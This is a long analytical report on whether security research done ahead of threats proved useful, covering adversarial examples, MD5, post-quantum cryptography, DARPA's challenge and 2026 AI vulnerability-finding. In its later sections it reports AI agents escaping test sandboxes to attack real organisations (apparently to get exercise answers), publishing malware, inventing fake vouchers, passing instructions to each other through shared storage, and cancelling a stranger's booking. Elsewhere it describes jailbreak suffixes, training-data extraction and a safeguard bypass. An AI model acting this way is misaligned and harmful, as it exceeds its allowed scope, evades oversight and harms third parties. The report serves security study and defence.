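| AI systems that find and repair software bugs | 2023 | 2025 | Unclear | Already happening |

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model get something wrong. Carlini shows a well-known one in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier labels a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then as guacamole with 99% confidence after a barely visible change to the pixels. Researchers found this effect in deep networks in 2013, and much of the work that followed assumed that attackers would use it once companies relied on such models.

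The attack reuses the method that trains the model. Training changes the model's parameters to make its error smaller. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image x by a small amount δ to make the error L larger:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Here f is the model, y is the correct label and ε is a small limit, such as 8/255 of the brightness range. The gradient of the error shows which way to change each pixel. Anyone can therefore attack a new defence almost automatically, and Carlini says he can tell within two days whether the defence works.

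Most early defences against inputs altered to fool image classifiers did not hold up. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Carlini, Athalye and Wagner, 2018) got around seven of nine defences, often because they had only made the gradient harder to follow. In a talk, Carlini breaks a more recent defence, from a leading security conference, by changing one character of code. Following the gradient had made the classifier more accurate, so he reversed the direction, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. The best defences' scores on the standard image test rose until 2020 and then barely moved for four years.

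Attackers seem to have ignored adversarial examples. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved such examples. They also looked at 9,000 samples from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the few others they examined used tricks known for decades.

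They concede that they can't prove no attacker computes gradients, and a successful attack might never reach a public database. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about network intrusion detection systems, but it relies on the same team for the claim, so it adds little independent evidence. It does offer a reason, which is that outsiders can't normally see the gradients of a company's deployed model.

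Some researchers saw the problem early. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (July 2018) argued that most papers on defences studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. In one of their examples, a person illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. He has no reason to make his changes invisible, because his viewers will put up with a cropped picture. Carlini (2021) likewise urged colleagues to move on to real systems with realistic attackers.

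Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Even if each paper took one person only a month, together they took more than 1,100 person-years, roughly 19 to 29 times the yearly effort that Chaver estimated for her whole shortlist of AI infrastructure problems.

Cakar, a Harvard student who published notes on a seminar there, reports that Carlini described the field as "making up adversaries so you can write papers about problems that don't exist". Carlini added that this was no longer true, because companies now deploy language models everywhere.

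### Why language models made the problem harder

Carlini suggests that the image researchers perhaps set themselves too hard a problem by defending against an attacker who knows everything about the model and can alter any pixel. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and a fourth author add that many evaluations lacked rigour and that researchers still don't fully understand why the weakness exists.

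They think language models make the situation worse. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small enough change to the image produces the wrong label. A chatbot is supposed to avoid harmful answers, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", and an attacker may type anything. Text also consists of separate words, so an attacker can't nudge it in the direction of the gradient. People still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, so a defence can pass every automated test and still fail against a clever person.

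Evaluation has new problems too. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that uses the same model to block answers gets a perfect score by definition, even if that model misses many harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so an outside researcher who gets a different result a month later can't tell why.

Prompt injection is a bit easier to define than harmful speech, since a tester can check whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted, but it shares most of the other difficulties. For example, an attacker can spread the attack over several steps whose intermediate results the tester never sees. In early 2025 there were also few downloadable models that used tools well enough for experiments. This is now less of an obstacle, since Xu and colleagues tested defences on 15 such models.

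Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may not produce meaningful progress. This now looks too pessimistic for prompt injection, given how rarely attacks succeed against the newest models. They would presumably answer that newer models resist typical attacks better but still aren't safe against the worst one, and the tests so far can't rule that out.

CaMeL avoids the difficulty because it doesn't need a model that can't be fooled. In his talk, Carlini similarly advises alignment researchers to avoid any problem they can't solve without also solving adversarial examples.

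The old work can be defended as science. A model that can't withstand tiny changes won't withstand arbitrary ones, so studying tiny changes was a reasonable first step, and the problem was precise enough for people to compare results. Rando and colleagues still recommend such well-defined problems. They also want each paper to state whether it addresses a real vulnerability or tries to improve scientific understanding. Many of the image papers seem to have claimed to address real vulnerabilities when their work was aimed at scientific understanding, which would have misled a funder who wanted usable defences.

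### What carried over to language models

Carlini said in 2023 that five years earlier he had dismissed language models as toys and thought his field was improving safety in "some distant future". That future came sooner than he expected, and some of the research could already be used.

Attack methods carried over best. Carlini and his colleagues adapted the gradient attack to text by repeatedly using the gradient to choose promising replacement words, testing them and keeping the best. This produces a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Strings they produced on Vicuna, a small downloadable model, also worked on much larger closed models, including GPT-4. Researchers had known for about 20 years that attacks often transfer between models.

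The practice of testing a defence with an attacker who knows how it works also carried over, and Anthropic's adaptive tests of its browser agents grew out of it. Most of the defences themselves did not carry over, though adversarial training, which Howe and colleagues tested on language models, partly did.

Research on memorised training data had practical results sooner. Carlini's team asked ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly, and it eventually printed pieces of its training data, at 150 times the usual rate. They discovered this by accident while trying to get harmful instructions out of a model. A developer can stop this trick by cutting off endless repetition, but the model still contains the data. The team found that training models to be polite and cautious does not remove it.

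Differential privacy is a real defence against this problem. It is a training method that sets a mathematically proven limit on how much any single example can affect the model's parameters. According to Cakar's notes, Carlini says that developers don't currently use this exact form because it is slow and makes models less useful. He expects that someone training a model on very sensitive data, such as patient records, would use something like it. The early work therefore provided both a warning and a defence before the most dangerous use became common.

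The difference may be that only the work on small image changes depended on attackers' choices. It assumed that they would prefer an invisible change to an easier trick. Memorisation is a property of the model, and it can expose someone's private data whatever the attacker's methods or motives. A defender who can't predict attackers would probably do better to work on problems like memorisation.

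Carlini judges security research by whether it changes what people who don't care about security do. By that standard, adversarial machine learning as a whole did badly. *The security of LLMs*, the notes Vaudano took on another of his lectures, reports Carlini's view that GPT-4 would have been identical if the field had never existed.

### MD5 and the forged Microsoft certificate

Researchers identified a weakness in MD5 many years before attackers exploited it. MD5 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. When an authority certifies a program or a website, it signs the fingerprint instead of the whole file. This is safe only if nobody can make a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. Someone who can make one can get the authority to sign a harmless file and then attach the signature to a harmful one.

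Cakar's notes give the history as Boaz Barak, the Harvard computer scientist who runs the seminar, presented it.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Cryptographers get MD5 |
| 1993 | Researchers publish a partial collision in its main internal component |
| 1996 | They find a full collision in that component |
| 2004 | They find a full collision in MD5 itself, in an hour on a cluster of computers |
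| 2005 | They make two certificates with the same fingerprint |
| 2006 | A laptop can find a collision in a minute |
| 2012 | Researchers discover Flame, malware that used a collision to forge a Microsoft certificate |

Many people regarded the early results against MD5 as academic. A replacement was available by 2002, when NIST standardised SHA-256, so the research met the lead-time condition and only adoption remained. Most organisations had time to switch in the eight years between the first full MD5 collision and the discovery of the Flame malware. But Microsoft still had a licensing service that issued certificates signed with MD5, and Flame's makers used it.

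The early research was very useful to everyone who acted on it. But unlike defences that protect each user who installs them, replacing MD5 left almost everyone exposed until the last important certificate issuer had switched, because an attacker needs only one issuer that still uses it.

Practitioners showed little interest in MD5 collisions, and later in adversarial images, so their lack of interest is poor evidence of whether an attack will matter. A better indication is whether the attacker has an easier way to get the same result. A phisher can rewrite a web page instead of making an adversarial image. Whoever wrote Flame wanted Windows computers to accept malware as genuine Microsoft software, and using an MD5 collision to forge a certificate was a very good way to do it.

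It may also be too soon to dismiss the research on images. In 2003, ten years after the first weakness in MD5 was found, no one had yet found a full collision, and a reviewer could have called the warnings a waste of time. The comparison is imperfect, because attackers in 2003 had no collision to use, while the attacks on images have worked since 2013.

### Encryption for a computer that does not exist yet

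Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, but NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Under a draft timetable from that November, NIST would discourage the most common key sizes after 2030 and forbid the vulnerable methods after 2035. In March 2025 the NCSC advised British organisations to identify by 2028 what they have to replace, finish the most urgent changes by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035.

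NIST's request and the final deadline are 19 years apart, the same interval as between the first published weakness in MD5 and the discovery of Flame.

The early start makes sense because attackers can already record data to decrypt later, a risk that Mosca's inequality takes into account. A diplomatic message sent in 2026 that must stay secret until 2050 needs encryption that withstands the computers of 2050. Digital signatures are mostly less urgent, since a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. The exception is equipment such as a satellite, if it can't be updated and will have to check signatures the same way for 20 years.

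Researchers spent much of the first eight years attacking the candidate algorithms. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, shortly after NIST had kept it for a further round of study. A government that had waited for an emergency and then chosen in a hurry might have adopted SIKE before anyone found the weakness.

Estimates of the threat have also changed. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague calculated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million. The reduction came from better algorithms and error correction, so anyone tracking only the size of the machines could easily have missed it.

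Governments can also relax their deadlines. In January 2025 the US government told its agencies to start requiring quantum-resistant products soon after such products became widely available. A new administration withdrew that instruction in June, but kept a January 2030 deadline for agencies to support TLS 1.3, the version of the web's encryption protocol that quantum-resistant methods need, or its successor.

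Nobody knows yet what this work was worth. If no large quantum computer exists by 2050, the migration will have prevented no decryption, though it may still have been the right choice given what people knew. Planning for quantum attacks is also easier than planning for AI. Peter Shor published the algorithm for the attack in 1994, so cryptographers know what the attacker will compute and are mainly unsure of the date. Researchers working on containing AI agents have to guess the method as well.

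### DARPA's bet on better models

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023. Teams had two years to build systems that find and repair bugs in open-source software without human help. The plan depended on language models being good enough at code by the end. After the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) acknowledged that it had not known whether its hypothesis would hold.

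An earlier contest, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, ran from 2014 to 2016. It produced fully automatic systems, but only for simplified programs on an artificial computer design, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the system that won the 2025 contest. Those systems relied on techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Teams in the later contest added language models to those techniques and worked on software that hospitals and power companies use.

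The contest also worked much like a staged commitment. The semifinal tested the idea after a year, and only the seven best teams advanced to the final, each receiving $2 million.

In the scored final round, the systems found 54 planted bugs and repaired 43 of them, or about 80%, according to MeriTalk. They also found 18 real bugs that the organisers had not planted, and the teams submitted 11 workable repairs. Nobody knows how many real bugs they missed. Team Atlanta, which won, reports an average cost of $152 per task in its *Latest News & Coverage* and contrasts this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay for reported bugs. The comparison somewhat favours the systems, because a task is not the same as a bug and rewards depend on how serious the bug is.

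The forecast was right, at least for the contest. It was easier than most forecasts in AI security because it covered only two years and concerned work that a computer can check, where language models have improved fastest. The results also came just in time, since within a year of the final Anthropic had a model that it judged too good at hacking for general release.

The research may stay useful for longer than a defence tuned to one model. The competing systems called commercial language models, so an operator can probably swap in a better model and keep the rest. Later models may also need less of the surrounding software, and then the test programs and the experience would be more useful than the code. Because the finalists had to publish their systems, attackers can also use the parts that find bugs.

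There is much less evidence about adoption. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reported that teams had released four of the systems as open-source software by the day of the results. According to The Record, DARPA and other agencies set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that could show they had put their systems to use in critical infrastructure, which suggests that the agencies did not expect publication alone to be enough for adoption. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the finalists' code and interviewed the teams, and they still describe deployment as an area where lessons are needed. It is unclear how many organisations run these systems today.

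A repair protects no one until the software's maintainers accept it and users install the new version. If adoption stays low, the challenge will turn out more like MD5 than you would expect from its results.

### What four chosen cases can show

Four cases can't show how often early research is useful, particularly when people remember some outcomes more than others. Suppose researchers start 40 projects ahead of a threat, and 10 turn out to be useful. If people write up 80% of the useful ones and 10% of the rest, the literature will contain eight successes and three failures. A reader would conclude that 73% of early projects succeed, when the true figure is 25%.

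Research on adversarial examples is known to have been a disappointment mainly because the field was huge and one of its best-known members says so publicly. If a two-person project prepared for an attack that nobody ever made, it would result in a paper with few citations, and nobody would give a lecture about what went wrong. The failures missing from the record are therefore probably small projects.

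Some successes are also missing from the record, because a defence that works so well that attackers never try leaves no incident and looks unnecessary. That can't explain the lack of attacks with adversarial images, because the defences were weak and few companies used them. It could matter for quantum-resistant encryption, where a complete success would look the same as a false alarm.

The cases are better for ruling out simple rules. MD5 shows that an accurate warning and a finished replacement are not enough. The image research shows that a method can be powerful and take few resources to study, yet be of no interest to attackers. DARPA's challenge is a single example of a plan that relied on better models and got them in time, and a contest with the same plan in 2017 would probably have failed.

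A fairer record would start with a complete list of projects, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Apruzzese and colleagues came close to making one when they went through 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Someone could return to all 88 in 2031, including any that had been forgotten, and check which threats had appeared and which defences people were using.

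## Evidence from 2026 on what defenders lacked when capable AI agents arrived

Events in 2026 let us make a first check on recent priorities now instead of waiting until 2031. During that year, AI models found software flaws faster than people could repair them, and AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. Most of the figures come from the companies and volunteers involved, and the gaps in defences look more obvious now than they did in 2025.

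### Bug reports worth reading

Apple and Microsoft ship curl, a free program for transferring data, with their operating systems. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote that his team of seven was getting three or four security reports a week, and that only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying for reports in early 2026 because AI-written junk had become so common.

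By April, junk reports were no longer a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) counted about twice as many reports as in 2025, and the curl team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools arrived. In May, curl was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. That comes to roughly one vulnerability a week, plus six reports that someone must read carefully to determine that they aren't vulnerabilities.

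Ending the rewards may explain part of the improvement, since the better reports began when curl returned to its old reporting system without them. Google suspended its own reward programme for open-source software from 1 October because of invalid reports, many of them apparently AI-written, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. But the end of curl's rewards can't explain why other projects were getting so many more useful reports.

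| Project | Before | During 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| curl | 3–4 reports a week | More than 1 a day |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | About 9 reports and enquiries a month | About 70 a month |
| rclone, a file-copying tool | About 20 reports in ten years | More than 40 in one month |

The OpenSSL figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Rclone's maintainer, quoted in Willison (2026), found something that needed attention in about 75% of the reports he received. Curl's 15–16% is based on a stricter standard because it counts only confirmed vulnerabilities.

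AI companies' own searches also support this. Anthropic hired six security firms to check what its Claude models had found in open-source software. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. A smaller share helps maintainers, because some of the confirmed flaws had already been reported and others are unlikely to be fixed. In October OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the run produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine, at about $1,300 each.

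*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* attributes the change to agents. In 2025, people mostly asked a chatbot to review a file and write a report, and nobody tested the result. Agents can run the program, check whether they can trigger each suspected flaw, and discard those they can't.

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, predicted that within months people would find large numbers of serious flaws simply by pointing an agent at source code. His forecast gave defenders little warning. Willison (2026) quoted it on 3 April, four days before writing about Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. DARPA gave more warning, since its 2023 contest already required systems that could both find and repair bugs. But the contest could only test whether a machine can write a repair, not whether a busy volunteer would have time to review it.

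### The repair shortage

Unrepaired flaws accumulated quickly, according to Anthropic's counts. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and the last row is the difference between the first two.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| No known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

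Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. For the spring, the security company Tuskira had calculated about 25 reports and 1.5 repairs a day, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Maintainers roughly doubled their pace, but the backlog still tripled. At about three repairs a day, they would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

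These numbers could be too low or too high. Some maintainers publish repairs without announcing them, so the true number is probably higher. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and some of those flaws may not be real. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. VulnCheck, a security company, found 27 repaired flaws on the public list when Anthropic was claiming 88 advisories. Anthropic has published many more details since, but outsiders still can't check most of the total.

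Maintainers' accounts also point to a backlog. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Curl refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which Stenberg (2026) called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He saw no sign of harm to users but conceded that it was too early to be sure. In October, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once. Less than a week later, Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced that people must report all but serious vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers could help. He accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor ones. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, released its yearly version two months late, mainly because its developers were dealing with AI-reported flaws.

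The capacity to check AI findings is also scarce. The firms that Anthropic hired had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route, partly because nobody had the capacity to report more. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

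Finished repairs also take time to reach users. Developers fixed a serious Linux flaw in the main stable versions in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the largest distributors, still listed their systems as vulnerable. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a related gap, where a project repairs its working copy of the code but not a version it has released. Tuskira estimates, based on the steps involved rather than measurement, that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a repair running in a company's systems.

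Attackers are acting faster once a flaw becomes public. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. A maintainer of the OCaml programming language saw probes of his website about ten minutes after developers began discussing a fix in public. The team behind PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, had planned to avoid this by keeping two flaws secret until the fix was ready. Researchers reported the flaws on 24 August, and the PHP team acknowledged them on 21 September. Word of the flaws leaked on 20 October, the day before the fix came out, and attacks were soon circulating.

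So far the backlog has probably caused much less harm than its size suggests. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October and has passed 4,000 for the year. Yet Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the US government had added only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The list omits attacks that nobody has noticed, but it suggests that defenders could get most of the benefit by quickly finding and fixing the few flaws that attackers will use.

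Money and authority over the code seem to matter more than any missing technique. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies that used a publicly available Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this to the companies' ability to change their code directly, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. ISRG, a non-profit that develops security software, guesses that well-resourced projects might remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, while most others stay extremely exposed.

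This favours research on tools that test a proposed repair thoroughly enough for a tired maintainer to accept it. It also favours work that makes whole classes of flaws impossible, such as moving old code to safer programming languages, which ISRG recommends and AI can now speed up. More methods of finding flaws would add to the queue. At least five industry coalitions and a US government programme to coordinate repairs were announced between May and July, but the announcements are not evidence that flaws have been repaired.

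Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a head start, but that head start lasted less than six months. By late September, Anthropic's researchers had found that GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, took full control of a test program in 4% of attempts, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Five weeks later, seven of every eight flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known fix.

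### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July, OpenAI agents working on hacking exercises escaped their test environment and spent five days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the exercises. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. SecurityWeek reports that the agents also hacked other organisations. In a separate episode on 19 July, agents gained extra privileges on one of OpenAI's machines through a publicly known flaw.

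OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past test runs. In six of them, the earliest from April, Claude had attacked a total of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests did have internet access because of a misunderstanding with the partner running them. In the most serious case, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners caught it.

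AISI's accident happened between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's had become public. In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, AISI counted 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. One agent spent more than a day trying to get strangers to accept malicious code into their project and invented other people to vouch for the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI believes the attempts caused no harm.

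| Protection | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the test | Present, but with a flaw nobody knew about | Assumed, but missing | Left out deliberately |
| Limits on credentials | One stolen credential helped the agents explore further | Some victims had weak passwords | Agents could open accounts under false identities |
| Detection | Too late to prevent five days of attacks | About three months late for the first case | A bystander gave a public warning in the worst case |
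| Notification | The victim announced it first | Followed the July review | Public report about a week later |

The frequencies don't apply to everyday use, because in every case the developers or testers had asked the models to hack something, often with safeguards off. They also vary widely. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's count comes to roughly one instance for every six attempts. The models and tasks differed, and AISI's agents all had open internet access. Hugging Face is also unusually exposed because its business involves running other people's code. Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them, so a company that reports no incidents may not have looked.

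Something similar can happen on a small scale in ordinary use. In August, Willison quoted an agent that was trying to get its user a place in an Australian gym class. It found that the booking system let anyone cancel a stranger's reservation, tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waiting list, and reported that its user had moved up from fourth to third.

Researchers had identified much of the missing protection in advance. O'Brien's respondents ranked agent monitoring 4th in early 2025. Dean's forecast and METR's June report had warned of rogue agents inside AI companies, though Dean expected them later.

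The same survey ranked tests of hacking ability 5th, and those are the tests that went wrong. None of its top five areas was about making such tests safe to run. Notifying victims was also absent from the top five, but a list of research topics would be unlikely to include it, because a company can quickly decide who will call the victim without new research.

### Whether ordinary security would have been enough

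The day after OpenAI's admission, Ptacek argued that a downloadable model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped and attacked most networks in the same way. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's test environments were better built. Much of what came out later supports him. AISI could have closed the network, Anthropic could have confirmed that its partner had done so, and OpenAI could have patched a machine with a publicly known flaw. On this view, defenders only needed to apply protections they already had.

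Installing updates would not have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, because they got out through a flaw that had no patch yet. Hugging Face's engineers accept that a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, but they argue that agents try many more routes and replace failed ones much faster, which makes every ordinary weakness more dangerous. Willison quotes someone who works on agent security at OpenAI as saying that good security depends on the habits of a whole staff, which take time to change.

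The cryptographer Matthew Green raises a harder problem, which is that isolating agents one at a time does not contain a group of them if they share anything they can write to. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, environments meant to close each one off from everything else, but they discovered that they could leave instructions for each other in storage that the sandboxes shared. The instructions changed what the recipients did. Green writes that if the shared storage were replaced with email or a chat program, you would have the ingredients of a worm.

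Ordinary security practice would probably have prevented AISI's accident and Anthropic's. It should also have shortened OpenAI's, in which an attack continued for five days, because someone watching the network would probably have noticed it sooner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said in October that staff can now intervene immediately when a model in training reaches parts of the internet it shouldn't, but the company added this monitoring only after a later breach involving Australia's Medicare system. Research is still needed on narrower problems than containing agents in general, including how to limit what large groups of agents can pass to each other and how to recognise an attack quickly in the records of thousands of simultaneous runs.

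### What the capability thresholds triggered

AI companies had promised to act when their models reached certain levels of ability, which made these levels the field's most formal signposts. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in hacking ability, a step it called precautionary. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the next level up (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, September 2026).

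A team that started work on the day of the first classification had just under seven months before the second. By then, the project to isolate AI agents from a company's network, with its 42-month lead time, would have been one-sixth finished. Seven months is enough to close a test network, patch machines and decide who may use a model's hacking abilities. OpenAI responded to the Critical classification mostly by restricting access, limiting the full abilities to a small group of testers.

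The attack on Hugging Face began only five months after the first classification. That left enough time for the simpler measures, but even after the classification, OpenAI did not apply them well enough to its own tests. Its April 2025 framework required safeguards against severe harm before a High model was released, and required them during development only for a Critical model. An unreleased model carried out the July attack. The security worker at OpenAI said it was an understatement to call the staff surprised by the jump in ability, even though the company had officially been prepared for High models since February. Companies therefore need to specify what changes internally when a model reaches a threshold, and evaluators have to check whether it has reached it while it is still in training.

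Semafor reported in February that Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can change such a commitment at any time before it binds, so defenders shouldn't count on a pause to give them the extra months they need.

Six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release because it judged that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. About two months later, it released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5. The US government soon imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic disabled customers' access. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, explains that researchers had got around the safeguards by asking the model to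 fix faulty code and then turning the output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs. She argues that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. If she is right, a threshold that cuts off hacking ability for everyone also takes repair tools away from maintainers who already have thousands of flaws to fix, so a plan for such a threshold should specify who keeps access.
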